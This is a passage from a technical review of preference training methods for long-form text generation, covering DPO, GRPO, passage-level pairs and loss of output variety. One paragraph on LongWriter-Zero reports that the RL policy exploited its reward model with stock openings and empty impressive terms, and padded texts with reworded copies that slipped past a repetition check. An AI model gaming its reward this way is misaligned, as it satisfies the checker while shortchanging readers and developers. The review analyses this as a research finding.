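They therefore made long examples with AgentWrite, a procedure in which GPT-4o plans a text and then writes it section by section, with the text so far in its prompt. Each section has a target of 200 to 1,000 words, because GPT-4o tended to fall short of longer targets. This produced 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words, which they added to the general chat data. The resulting models are LongWriter-9B, based on GLM-4-9B, and LongWriter-8B, based on Llama 3.1.

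Long examples alone were not enough to produce long outputs. In another run, Bai and colleagues replaced the AgentWrite examples with 6,000 existing texts of similar length and had a model write an instruction for each. On requests for 4,000 words or more, every output was less than a third of the requested length. They attribute this to messy web text and instructions unlike those of real users. The length of the longest SFT example may limit how much a model can write, but the model also has to learn which requests call for long answers.

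In the SFT stage, performance on long outputs suffered when the loss gave every text equal weight, so Bai and colleagues gave every token equal weight instead. Length-normalised DPO also gives every text the same total weight, so it could have a similar weakness when a dataset mixes long and short pairs.

### LongWriter's preference pairs

LongBench-Write, the project's benchmark, has 120 prompts that each specify a length. Half are in English and half in Chinese, with Chinese lengths counted in characters. The benchmark gives each output two scores out of 100. If $l$ is the requested length and $l'$ the actual length, the length score is

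$$S_l=\begin{cases}100\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\dfrac{l'/l-1}{3}\right) & \text{if } l'>l\\[8pt]100\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\dfrac{l/l'-1}{2}\right) & \text{if } l'\le l\end{cases}$$

For a 10,000-word request, a text of 10,000 words gets a length score of 100, one of 20,000 gets 67 and one of 5,000 gets 50. The score falls to zero at a third of the requested length or at four times that length. For the quality score, $S_q$, GPT-4o is told to ignore length and rates relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience from 1 to 5.

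Bai and colleagues also used $S_l$ to build their training pairs. LongWriter-9B wrote four drafts for each of about 4,000 long-writing prompts. They combined $S_l$ with a quality score from an earlier project's method, then used the highest-scoring draft as the chosen response and one of the other three, picked at random, as the rejected response. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average gap within a pair is 1.4 standard deviations, compared with 2.1 if the best draft were always paired with the worst. Random selection gives weaker contrasts, but it prevents the rejected responses from being mostly drafts that broke down.

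Bai and colleagues added these pairs to about 50,000 general chat pairs and trained LongWriter-9B for 250 updates. The settings follow the earlier project. They do not state beta. They also do not state the maximum sequence length, so it's unclear whether the model was trained on the longest drafts in full.

A program can count words without error, so including $S_l$ has a clear advantage over relying on a judge. Including $S_l$ also makes the preferred length depend on the prompt, so a policy that always wrote more would do badly on these pairs.

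### What changed after DPO

The table compares LongWriter-9B before and after DPO.

| Requested words | Prompts | Length score | Quality score | Mean words requested | Mean words written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 26 | 83.9 → 82.5 | 86.2 → 88.2 | 294 | 326 → 317 |
| 500–2,000 | 36 | 75.6 → 81.7 | 84.8 → 86.1 | 894 | 1,112 → 1,005 |
| 2,000–4,000 | 31 | 76.0 → 76.8 | 80.2 → 85.7 | 2,477 | 3,371 → 2,972 |
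| 4,000–20,000 | 27 | 80.3 → 90.3 | 77.3 → 81.6 | 8,000 | 7,528 → 8,598 |

The last column shows that after DPO the model wrote less in the three lower ranges, where it had been writing too much, and more only in the highest range, where its average had been too low. A general preference for longer text cannot produce this pattern, so the model must have learned something about how length should depend on the request.

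In the highest range, the model now slightly overshoots on average. The median length also exceeds the median request of 6,000 words, having risen from 6,678 to 7,186. The formula for $S_l$ may be responsible. It penalises a text of half the requested length more than one of twice the length, so a model that cannot control its length precisely scores best by writing slightly more than requested.

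The rise in $S_l$ from 80.3 to 90.3 is substantial. If every text were too short, the average shortfall would have dropped from about 28% to about 16%. But the range has only 27 prompts, so a single text going from 0 to 100 would move the average by 3.7 points. The same formula also helped select the training pairs, so the gain confirms that DPO can teach what the labels reward but doesn't show a broader improvement in planning long texts. Bai and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across all ranges, although the length score fell slightly for requests under 500 words.

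The evidence that quality improved is weaker. On the English prompts, the average quality score fell from 83.5 to 83.1, and in the highest range it fell from 77.4 to 75.7. Since the two languages have equal numbers of prompts, the Chinese average must have risen from about 81 to 88, which accounts for the whole overall gain. Perhaps the Chinese preference data were better, or GPT-4o scored the two languages differently.

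GPT-4o's ratings are also a rough measure. Their rank correlation with human ratings was 0.51, nearly as high as the 0.55 between human annotators. When four annotators ranked the outputs of different models, they preferred the DPO model to LongWriter-9B in 58% of cases. If each of the 120 prompts counts as one comparison, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, so the preference is probably real but modest.

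It is uncertain how much of this comes from the 4,000 long pairs, because Bai and colleagues did not train a version on the 50,000 general pairs alone. Preferences learned from short answers may also improve long ones.

Bai and colleagues consider the fairest comparison to be between the finished LongWriter model and GLM-4-9B-chat, which had the same general SFT and DPO data but none of the AgentWrite material. Overall quality was almost identical, at 85.4 and 85.5. LongWriter scored 7.3 points higher for breadth and depth but about 3 points lower for coherence, clarity and reading experience. It did better on academic writing, at 88.1 compared with 83.0, and worse on literature and creative writing, at 76.1 compared with 82.6. Bai and colleagues suspect that writing the SFT examples section by section damaged their narrative flow. If so, DPO did not repair the damage. The policy can learn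 only from differences between the two texts in a preference pair, and all four drafts for a prompt may have shared the same weakness.

DPO did not remove the length limit either. The longest outputs of all three LongWriter models were between 10,000 and 20,000 words, and fewer than 100 SFT examples were longer than 20,000. Training on a model's own drafts can teach it which of its usual lengths suits a request, but the drafts contain no examples of lengths it cannot yet write.

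Another team trained on pairs of whole texts as a baseline for LongDPO, which works with passages.

### Evidence from long reasoning traces

*Olmo 3* applies DPO to a different kind of long text. Its Think models write out their reasoning, often over thousands of tokens, before answering. The developers used delta learning, with chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, both in reasoning mode. They trained with a length-normalised DPO loss and a beta of 5.

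The maximum sequence length was about 16,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8,000 for the 32-billion one. A 10,000-word text would fit within the first limit but not the second. The larger model's limit was probably lower because of memory or cost. The reasoning models' outputs averaged more than 10,000 tokens during later reinforcement learning, so 8,000 is tight for this kind of text. *Limite 1B* used the same two source models with a limit four times that of the 7-billion-parameter model.

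The table gives scores for the smaller model, which trained on 150,000 pairs.

| Test | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, length-controlled) | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 30.0 | 28.3 |

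DPO can improve a model that writes this much. The gains in mathematics persisted when the model had up to 32 attempts at each problem, so DPO did more than make the model likelier to produce on its first try a solution it could already find. The decline on precise instructions is a concern for long-form writing, where a request may contain a dozen constraints. The 32-billion-parameter model also declined on both instruction tests. Later reinforcement learning, which directly rewarded the model for meeting such constraints, more than made up the loss.

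Settings that work for short answers may not suit long ones. The learning rate for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was less than a tenth of that for its non-reasoning counterpart, although both used the same loss and beta. The developers also tuned the number of preference pairs, because performance peaked and then declined with further training. They chose preference data that encouraged concise answers for the non-reasoning models, but relied mainly on the averaging in the loss to account for length in the reasoning models.

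Reasoning traces are only partly comparable to prose because a trace can repeat itself, change direction or spend pages on a mistake without harm if the final answer is correct. The evaluation removes the trace before scoring the answer, so none of these results measure the quality of the long text. The pairs also have an unusually large quality gap, which two competent drafts of a novel would rarely match. On a set of ten tests, the model behind the chosen responses averages 83.2 and the one behind the rejected responses averages 35.1.

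### Reinforcement learning with separate rewards

Some of the LongWriter team later turned to reinforcement learning. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5-32B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this method the policy writes several drafts for each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A draft with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

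$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of drafts. Wu and colleagues compute three such advantages and average them:

- The length reward is 1 within a target range, which another model estimates from the prompt. A 3,000-word request has a range of 2,700 to 3,300 words. Shorter texts lose reward in proportion to the shortfall, and longer ones lose it gradually up to a maximum length.
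- The writing reward comes from a 72-billion-parameter reward model fitted to human preferences between texts.
- The format reward requires a planning section followed by the answer, and penalises repeated content.

A DPO label combines length and quality into a single preference. With separate rewards in GRPO, a draft that is well written but too short scores well on quality and poorly on length. Normalising each reward separately prevents any one of them from dominating just because its scale is larger. But GRPO, like DPO, doesn't distinguish good passages from bad ones within a draft, because every token gets the same overall advantage.

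The run used no KL penalty. Drafts could be up to 14,000 tokens long (about 10,500 words), including the planning section, so the run did not train on longer texts than LongWriter's SFT stage did. Before reinforcement learning, the team also continued pretraining the model on 30 billion tokens, mostly books.

The finished model scored 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,200 writing prompts, while DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored 8.55. On Arena-Write, which compares models in pairs, its Elo rating was 1,447 against DeepSeek-R1's 1,343, which implies that it would win about 65% of direct comparisons between the two. The next table shows how much each training stage contributed.

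| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | WritingBench | Arena-Write Elo |
|---|---|---|
| SFT with LongWriter's examples | 8.08 | 964 |
| Reinforcement learning without planning | 8.04 | 668 |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.12 | 1,221 |
| Further pretraining, then reinforcement learning with planning | 8.69 | 1,447 |

Starting from the same base model, reinforcement learning barely beat SFT on WritingBench, and without the planning section it did slightly worse. Most of its gain on WritingBench appeared only after the additional pretraining. On Arena-Write, that pretraining raised SFT's rating only from 964 to 971. The larger differences on Arena-Write should be treated with some caution, because the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was also the model from which the team had built its writing reward, and this could favour a policy trained on that reward. Only 40% of the Arena-Write prompts require more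 than 2,000 words, so the rating only partly measures long writing.

On LongBench-Write, LongWriter-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 84.2 for length and 88.4 for quality, compared with 82.6 and 85.4 for the DPO version of LongWriter-9B. This small lead doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning is better than DPO for long texts, because LongWriter-Zero also has more than three times as many parameters, a different base model, further pretraining and a planning stage.

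Reinforcement learning also caused failures that training on a fixed set of pairs would be less likely to cause. The policy learned to use stock openings, such as "Early morning", and sophisticated-sounding terms because they raised the writing reward model's score, even where the terms added nothing. To reach the target length, it sometimes inserted slightly reworded copies of earlier passages, which the repetition check sometimes missed. Wu and colleagues reduced these problems with stricter checks but did not eliminate them. A policy trained with DPO can learn similar faults if the judge rewards them, but during offline training it cannot keep searching for new ways to exploit the judge.

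The other main difference is the computing power needed to write new drafts. LongWriter used 16,000 drafts, four for each of 4,000 prompts, all written once. Bai and colleagues report that one H800 GPU writes 10,000 tokens in 55 seconds. At that speed, 16,000 drafts of that length would take about 240 GPU-hours, or less if the GPU wrote several at once. In reinforcement learning, the policy has to write new drafts throughout training. For *Olmo 3*, writing them took about five times as much computing power as the training itself for the 32-billion-parameter model and 14 times as much for the smaller one.

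### Drift in both directions

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, observed that policies trained with reinforcement learning often drifted towards writing too little in long narratives and too much in short pieces such as greetings and slogans. DPO on chat answers usually leads only to excess length.

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with GRPO and a judge that compares two drafts, giving +2 to the winner and −2 to the loser. They deducted up to 5 points from long narratives below a minimum length, and the same from short pieces above a maximum. A narrative that won its comparison but was far too short would therefore score −3, less than the −2 for a losing draft of adequate length. They also deducted 5 points if the model failed to plan a long narrative or planned a short piece.

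The drift towards short narratives may partly reflect the training limit of 4,000 tokens per response, including the plan. A story that reached the limit would break off before its ending and probably lose its comparison, so training would have favoured shorter stories. Cutting off the longer text in a DPO pair can have the opposite effect and teach the model not to stop.

With all the rewards, the 8-billion-parameter model's WritingBench score rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100. Its score for meeting length requirements rose less, from 76.9 to 80.6. The longest of these narratives, at 4,000 tokens, would be only about 3,000 words, so it's uncertain whether the same penalties would prevent drift in a text three or four times as long.

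## Training on preferences between passages

A *passage pair* consists of a single opening and two continuations of it, one preferred to the other. For a story that has reached the end of its second chapter, the model might write several versions of the next few pages, and a judge would pick the best. Training then compares only those pages. With a prompt $x$, an opening $h$, a chosen continuation $c_w$ and a rejected one $c_l$, the loss on a pair is

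$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_w\mid x,h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_w\mid x,h)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_l\mid x,h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_l\mid x,h)}\right)$$

This is ordinary DPO with the opening treated as part of the prompt. Counting the opening as part of both responses would give the same loss, because its log-ratio would appear in both implicit rewards and cancel.

When two whole drafts are compared, the fifth page of each follows a different first four pages. *From Utterance to Vividity* (2026), on subtitle translation, and *Fine-grained Video Dubbing Duration Alignment with Segment Supervised Preference Optimization* (2025) both object that such segments are not fairly comparable. DPO's derivation doesn't require them to be, since it scores only complete responses, so the mismatch adds noise but doesn't make the method invalid. Noise from earlier choices of setting,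 names and narrator doesn't average out within a long text, but comparing passages that continue the same opening removes it.

### Building pairs by tree search

*LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used passage pairs to train two LongWriter models, one based on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen2.5 7B. For each of 2,500 user instructions, the model writes four possible first passages of up to 2,048 tokens each. One of them becomes the opening, and the model writes four possible second passages to follow it. This continues until the text has four passages, so its maximum length is 8,192 tokens, or about 6,100 words.

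A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rates each passage from 1 to 5 on accuracy, usefulness to the user, safety, format and logic, breadth without repetition, reading experience, and insight. It is instructed to ignore whether the text meets the requested length. Monte Carlo tree search selects which passage to continue, favouring highly rated passages and giving a bonus to those it has visited less often. It also passes ratings from later passages back to earlier ones.

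To avoid contradictions, the judge lists the factual statements in each selected passage and stores them in a memory, leaving out any that conflict with its own knowledge. Before the search selects a later passage, the judge compares relevant parts of it with the stored statements. If it finds a contradiction, the search moves on to the next candidate. This filter makes more sense for reports than for fiction, since the invented premise of a fantasy novel might never enter the memory.

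Each layer of the tree supplies one pair. The chosen passage is the highest-rated one without a contradiction, and the rejected passage is a random pick from the rest. A contradictory passage is therefore never the chosen one, but training discourages it only if it is picked as the rejected one. With four layers, 2,500 instructions give at most 10,000 pairs.

Many of the chosen passages were still poor, so the search has a further step for those with an average rating of 2.5 or less. Wherever another candidate scored higher than the chosen passage on one of the seven criteria, the judge explains why and makes a short writing suggestion. The model then writes a new passage from the same opening, with up to three of these suggestions in its prompt, and the new passage replaces the chosen one.

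### Comparison with whole-text DPO

As a baseline, Ping and colleagues had each model write four complete responses to every instruction. They used the highest-rated response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Both methods also used the UltraFeedback chat pairs. The table gives length and quality scores on LongBench-Write's English requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words. The model rewrites a chosen passage if its rating is at or below the threshold.

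| Training | Llama, length | Llama, quality | Qwen, length | Qwen, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 80.80 | 79.20 | 58.69 | 78.13 |
| Whole-text DPO | 81.07 | 80.90 | 60.89 | 78.82 |
| Passage pairs, no critiques | 83.93 | 79.51 | 63.98 | 80.20 |
| Passage pairs, model critiques itself | 83.62 | 81.38 | 65.20 | 78.24 |
| LongDPO, mean of three thresholds | 87.77 | 81.94 | 67.66 | 83.17 |
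| LongDPO, threshold of 2.5 | 88.25 | 85.06 | 71.14 | 85.41 |

Whole-text DPO barely changed the four scores, while LongDPO raised them all. Training on passage pairs without critiques gave length scores about 3 points higher than whole-text DPO on both models, and critiques from the larger judge added another 4 points on average. Most of the gain in quality also depended on those critiques. When the model critiqued its own passages, length scores were hardly higher than with no critiques.

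LongDPO used a 70-billion-parameter model to generate suggestions for improving its smaller models' weakest passages. The baseline had no such suggestions, so part of the result is a transfer of skill from the stronger model. Developers could also use a stronger model's suggestions to improve whole drafts, and a fairer baseline would have done so.

The threshold of 2.5 also makes the method look somewhat better than the other settings do. Ping and colleagues tried thresholds of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. The Llama model's quality score was 85.06 at 2.5, but 80.20 and 80.55 at the other two, slightly below whole-text DPO. The gain in length was more robust, with all three settings at least 5 points above whole-text DPO.

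This range appears to contain only 12 prompts, judging by the trained models' detailed quality ratings. Changing one text's score from 0 to 100 would therefore raise the average by 8.3 points, more than the Llama model's gain over the baseline. The similar result on Qwen makes it less likely that the gain is due to chance.

It's unclear why length improved even though the judge had instructions to ignore it. Perhaps some candidates ended the text too early while others carried on. A judge would often rate the early endings lower for being incomplete, which would teach the model not to stop early.

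Passage training did not overcome the limit set by supervised fine-tuning. Ping and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-14B, which scored only 19.6 for length in this range. Whole-text DPO lowered that score to 18.3 and LongDPO raised it only to 21.5, although LongDPO also raised quality from 82.4 to 86.0.

Human annotators compared text from the LongDPO models with text from the same models before LongDPO training. For consistency, they preferred the LongDPO text in 61.7% of cases and the original models' text in 21.6%. Results for diversity and informativeness were similar. The annotators did not compare LongDPO with whole-text DPO, so this evidence supports the training procedure as a whole rather than the use of passages in particular.

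### Completing a text of 32,000 tokens

*LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can follow instructions through a very long output. (Another benchmark of the same name, listed by He and colleagues, is for outputs of about 8,000 tokens.) In one task, the model writes weekly diary entries for a biologist who visits a farmers' market every five weeks, starting in week 10. The completion rate is the share of required parts the model writes, and a second score measures how well it follows specific instructions, such as the market visits. The table shows both as percentages for the 32,000-token version.

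| Training | Llama, completion | Llama, instructions | Qwen, completion | Qwen, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 34.50 | 33.60 | 58.67 | 33.58 |
| Whole-text DPO | 65.24 | 32.47 | 82.23 | 29.02 |
| LongDPO's data, ordinary DPO loss | 67.79 | 31.85 | 83.78 | 28.82 |
| LongDPO | 68.35 | 33.69 | 84.95 | 29.86 |

Whole-text DPO accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement in completion on both models, so most of the gain did not depend on passage pairs. An earlier preprint by Ping and colleagues gave LongDPO's completion rate on the Llama model as 66.96, which would make the advantage of passage pairs even smaller. Some of the gain from whole-text DPO may have come from UltraFeedback's short chat answers rather than the whole-text pairs, but no run used UltraFeedback alone to measure their effect.

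To test the loss itself, Ping and colleagues kept LongDPO's training data but used the ordinary DPO loss (third row). They don't explain how they turned the passages into complete responses. On the Llama model, LongDPO's data raised completion by 2.6 points over whole-text DPO, and the passage loss added another 0.6. On Qwen, the gains were 1.6 and 1.2 points. The better data therefore mattered at least as much as the loss.

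None of these methods made the models much better at following the specific instructions. The Llama model's score stayed at about a third, and Qwen's fell slightly. A third measure, which counts instructions over the whole task, rose from 10.0 to 22.15 for the Llama model with LongDPO. But this measure is roughly the product of the other two, so nearly all of the rise came from the model writing more of the required parts. In the diary example, the original model correctly included the market in week 10 but wrongly sent the biologist to a botanical garden in week 15, while the LongDPO model got both weeks right. Such corrections were probably rare, since the average scores hardly improved.

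### A doubtful score and a narrow memory test

Ping and colleagues also report that LongDPO preserved general abilities that whole-text DPO damaged. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the Qwen model fell from 74.16 to 63.67 after whole-text DPO but scored 74.25 after LongDPO. However, the same table also gives 63.67 as the Llama model's MMLU score after LongDPO. The match could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely. The figure is the same in the preprint and the published version, so comparing them doesn't show whether it is an error.

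Results on other tests are mixed. After whole-text DPO, Qwen's two scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 6.0 and 4.1 points, while its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed almost unchanged at 83.9. LongDPO avoided most of the TruthfulQA loss. Whole-text DPO may have done some damage, but the ten-point fall on MMLU is not reliable evidence of it.

The evidence for the memory is also limited. The Qwen model's average on a set of fact-checking tasks fell from 72.9 to 72.3 without the memory and rose to 73.7 with it. In those tasks a model checks claims against a document, so the scores don't show whether its own long texts contradict themselves less often.

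### Labels from finished texts

A passage can read well and still make the story hard to continue. *SuperWriter* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) judges early decisions by the finished texts that follow from them. Its model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, writes a plan, then a draft, then a revision, and each stage has its own preference pairs.

For each prompt, the model writes five plans, four drafts of each plan and three revisions of each draft, which gives 60 finished texts. Another model, QwQ-32B, scores each text three times on six criteria that depend on the kind of writing. The top sixth of the ranked texts get a reward of +2, the next sixth +1, the middle third 0, the next sixth −1 and the bottom sixth −2. A draft's reward is the average of its three revisions' rewards, and a plan's reward is the average of its four drafts' rewards. Wu and colleagues then pair the best plan with each of the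 two worst. For the two best plans, they pair the best draft with the worst, and they pair revisions in the same way. Every stage uses the ordinary DPO loss.

A plan's label thus reflects the results of 12 complete texts, although the plan itself is short. This avoids much of the dilution that affects whole-text pairs, and the averaging reduces the judge's random errors but doesn't eliminate them. If all five plans were equally good and the 12 results for each were independent, the best and worst plans would still differ by about 0.9 on average, on a scale from −2 to +2, because they were selected as the extremes. A developer should require a larger gap before treating the difference as real.

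The measured benefit of hierarchical DPO was very small, at 0.04 of a total gain of 1.08 points on WritingBench. The starting model scored 7.43 out of 10. Supervised fine-tuning on finished texts alone raised this to 8.21, fine-tuning on all three stages raised it to 8.47, and adding hierarchical DPO raised it to 8.51. Wu and colleagues treat this as evidence that hierarchical DPO is effective, but they report no comparison with whole-text DPO and no measure of uncertainty for the difference. The benchmark may have left little room for improvement, since even DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.55. The model also scored 6.3 for meeting length requirements, compared with 7.7 for LongWriter-8B, because its fine-tuning data favoured long outputs even for short tasks.

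### Dividing one label into many

LongDPO and SuperWriter both need extra judgments. Autoregressive DPO (ADPO) makes the comparison finer without any. Introduced by Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, it divides each response into $m$ parts and compares the first part with the first, the second with the second, and so on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{w,i}-\beta\,\ell_{l,i}\big)\right]$$

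Here $\ell_{w,i}$ and $\ell_{l,i}$ are the log-ratios of the $i$-th parts of the chosen and rejected responses, each given the text before it. With $m=1$ this is plain DPO. Oi and colleagues distinguish a response's length in tokens from its *feedback length*, the number of units that the loss compares, and show that a developer can choose the feedback length independently of the token length. The developer can either give every part a fixed number of tokens or split every response into the same number of equal parts.

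Dividing responses into many small parts worked best. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.3% with plain DPO, 41.0% with two parts, 44.1% with 16 and 45.8% with 128. On GSM8K, two of the four models did no better with two parts than with plain DPO, while 128 or more parts helped all four. Oi and colleagues suggest that dividing a response into a few large parts splits it at unnatural points. Outputs usually grew slightly longer, but one Gemma model's outputs more than doubled in length on harder mathematics problems.

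It isn't obvious how to apply these settings to long writing. Dividing a 500-token answer into 128 parts gives about four tokens per part. For a 20,000-token report, a developer could keep 128 parts of about 156 tokens each, or keep the four-token parts and use 5,000 of them. Oi and colleagues tested only mathematics and chat, so neither choice has support from experiments on long texts.

The loss addresses early saturation because each part has its own weight. With 256 parts and a beta of 0.1, the log-probabilities of two 20,000-token texts must change by about 0.13 nats per token to reach a margin of 2 in every part, compared with 0.0005 under plain DPO.

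But ADPO doesn't locate the passage that decided the label. At the start of training, every part has a weight of one half, so the gradient is identical to plain DPO's. Later, the parts with the smallest margins get the most weight, whether or not they matter. If the judge rejected a report for one contradiction, ADPO still trains the model to prefer every part of the other report. The loss is the negative log-probability that the chosen text wins all $m$ comparisons, which is a much stronger claim than the judge made. This pushes the model away from the ideal policy described by Rafailov and colleagues, which would leave irrelevant tokens unchanged. The parts ADPO compares also follow different openings, whereas the passages in a LongDPO pair follow the same one.

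### Local and global preferences

LongDPO's pairs are based on real judgments, and their shorter length strengthens the signal. Under the earlier assumptions, a pair of 2,048-token passages reaches a margin of 2 after an average change of 0.005 nats per token. That is four times the change for an 8,192-token text but only about a seventh of the change for a 300-token answer, so a developer would probably need a lower beta for passages too. If a flaw affects a fixed number of tokens in one passage, the signal-to-noise ratio is twice that for an 8,192-token text, and a quarter as many pairs would give the same precision. The shared opening should improve the ratio further.

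The limit on passage length also reduces the length problem. Two passages can never differ by more than 2,048 tokens, about half the average gap between LongWriter-8B's drafts of the VOLTBench story. Two continuations from the middle of a long text will often both reach the limit and so have the same length. But passages cut off at the limit may end mid-sentence, and they contain no end-of-text marker, so only the passages that finish a text teach the model where to stop.

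Against these advantages, the judge sees the opening and the new passage but nothing that comes after. It can notice that a character's eyes have changed colour since the first chapter. It can't tell whether a slow scene prepares a good ending, or whether revealing the murderer in chapter two leaves the other chapters with nothing to do. The formula for perfect credit assignment describes what a correct label would need. Summed over a passage $c$, it becomes

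$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(c\mid x,h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid x,h)}=r(c)+V^*(\text{text after }c)-V^*(\text{text before }c)$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward for the passage itself and $V^*$ is the value of a partial text. Two continuations of the same opening share the last term, so the better one has the higher sum of immediate quality and future prospects. A judge who rates only the passage captures the first of these and has to guess the second. LongDPO's search passes later ratings back up the tree, which may help, but each of those ratings also concerns a single passage.

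Some faults show only when passages are read together. A report can have ten sound sections in the wrong proportions, and a novel can have good chapters that all follow the same pattern. LongDPO's memory wouldn't detect either fault, since it stores facts rather than structure.

The available ratings show no clear loss of coherence from passage training. On the longest requests, the Llama model's coherence score was 77.1 after whole-text DPO and 85.4 after LongDPO. Qwen's score was 83.3 before training and after either method. The Llama difference amounts to only four rating points in total across 12 prompts, each rated on a five-point scale, and a general coherence rating may miss structural faults.

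The amount of computation depends on how widely the tree branches. If the search expands only one passage per layer, it writes 16 passages, or up to about 33,000 tokens, the same as four complete drafts of the maximum length. A full tree would have 340 passages and nearly 700,000 tokens. The judge must also read each passage with the text before it, about 82,000 tokens in total for the narrow tree, compared with 33,000 for four whole drafts. This reading grows with the square of the text's length, though a program can reduce the work by storing the judge's computations for text that several passages share.

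Developers could judge each candidate passage by finished texts that continue from it, as SuperWriter judges plans. This would account for the passage's effect on the rest of the text, but the model would have to write much more. For a 13,000-token text with six branching points, four candidates at each and three completions per candidate, it would write about 470,000 tokens per prompt, compared with 52,000 for four whole drafts. To reduce this, developers could use finished texts only for the plan and a few major turning points, and rate the passages in between directly. They could also mix passage pairs with some whole-text pairs, so that structural faults still affect training. No one has compared either combination with its component methods at this length.

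Work on reinforcement learning gives some indirect support for intermediate feedback. *R2-Write* (2026) trains writing models to reflect on their drafts and revise them, and reports further gains from adding rewards for intermediate steps.

LongDPO's training texts are also much shorter than the longest texts requested. A 10,000-word text would need seven layers of 2,048-token passages instead of four, and a 20,000-word one would need 14. The judge would have to rate the last passages after openings of more than 10,000 or 20,000 tokens, and a chat model is more likely to overlook a contradiction at those lengths. The openings would also become less realistic. During the search, each new passage follows a series of selected ones, whereas in use the model must continue whatever it has written, including its weaker pages.

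## Repetition and loss of variety

A judge who compares passages or short answers will rarely see the same stock phrase twice within one text. If a model uses a phrase once every ten pages on average, and the occurrences are independent, the phrase appears more than once in 0.5% of one-page texts and 96% of fifty-page texts. Labels on short texts therefore give almost no signal against repetition that readers of a long text will easily notice. The model's earlier pages are also part of its context, so each use of a phrase can make the next more likely.

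Repetition within a text is a separate problem from sameness between texts. Ten stories can each be free of repetition and still share a heroine, a setting and an ending. DPO on pairs of long texts could reduce repetition within a text, since the judge can see it and prefer the draft without it. It is much less able to reduce sameness between texts, because the judge compares two drafts for one prompt. If both drafts call the heroine Elara, the name doesn't affect the label.

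### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out that without the KL penalty, a policy could put all its probability on one of several equally good texts and still earn the maximum reward. With the penalty, texts with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, but a low beta still concentrates probability on texts whose rewards are only slightly higher.

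Those slight differences need not reflect quality. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, cite evidence that human annotators prefer familiar content. Suppose the reference model names its heroine Elara in 20% of stories, and judges pick such a story in 55% of comparisons with an otherwise equal one. With a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy would use the name in 65% of stories. With a beta of 0.0015, scaled down for 20,000-token texts, it would use the name in practically all of them. Familiar plots and phrases would become more common in the same way, though real training stops well short of this optimum.

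### Variety at each training stage

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared successive versions of two open models, Zephyr and Tülu 3. Each version answered each of 200 questions about common misconceptions ten times. Liu grouped two answers together if the letter pairs they shared made up at least 40% of all the distinct letter pairs across the two answers. The table gives the percentage of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group, and the average number of groups per question.

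| Stage | Zephyr, one group (%) | Zephyr, groups | Tülu 3, one group (%) | Tülu 3, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0 | 9.28 | 0.0 | 9.46 |
| After SFT | 1.5 | 8.63 | 0.0 | 9.02 |
| Finished model | 4.0 | 8.01 | 0.5 | 9.31 |

Zephyr's last stage was DPO on UltraFeedback, and Liu concludes that DPO, not SFT, causes the collapse. The evidence is thin, because the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% amounts to five questions and SFT reduced the average number of groups about as much as DPO did. Tülu 3's final model also went through reinforcement learning after DPO, and its preference data came from a different mix of sources. The comparison shows that the whole recipe matters, but not which part of it preserved variety in Tülu 3.

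These results are also weak evidence about long texts. Liu's usual limit was 40 tokens per answer. In a separate test of Qwen3-14B on 50 questions, the share of questions whose answers formed a single group fell from 32% at that limit to 10% at 100 tokens and 8% at 200. At 10,000 words, the measure would probably err in the opposite direction and count two unrelated novels as the same answer, because almost every common letter pair occurs somewhere in a long English text.

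Experiments on fiction show a larger loss, most of it before DPO. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 outputs per prompt from each stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, to measure how much the outputs differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, SFT removed 38% of the base model's variety in the Instruct models and 62% in the Think models. DPO then removed another 23% of the base model's variety in the Instruct models and 4% in the Think models.

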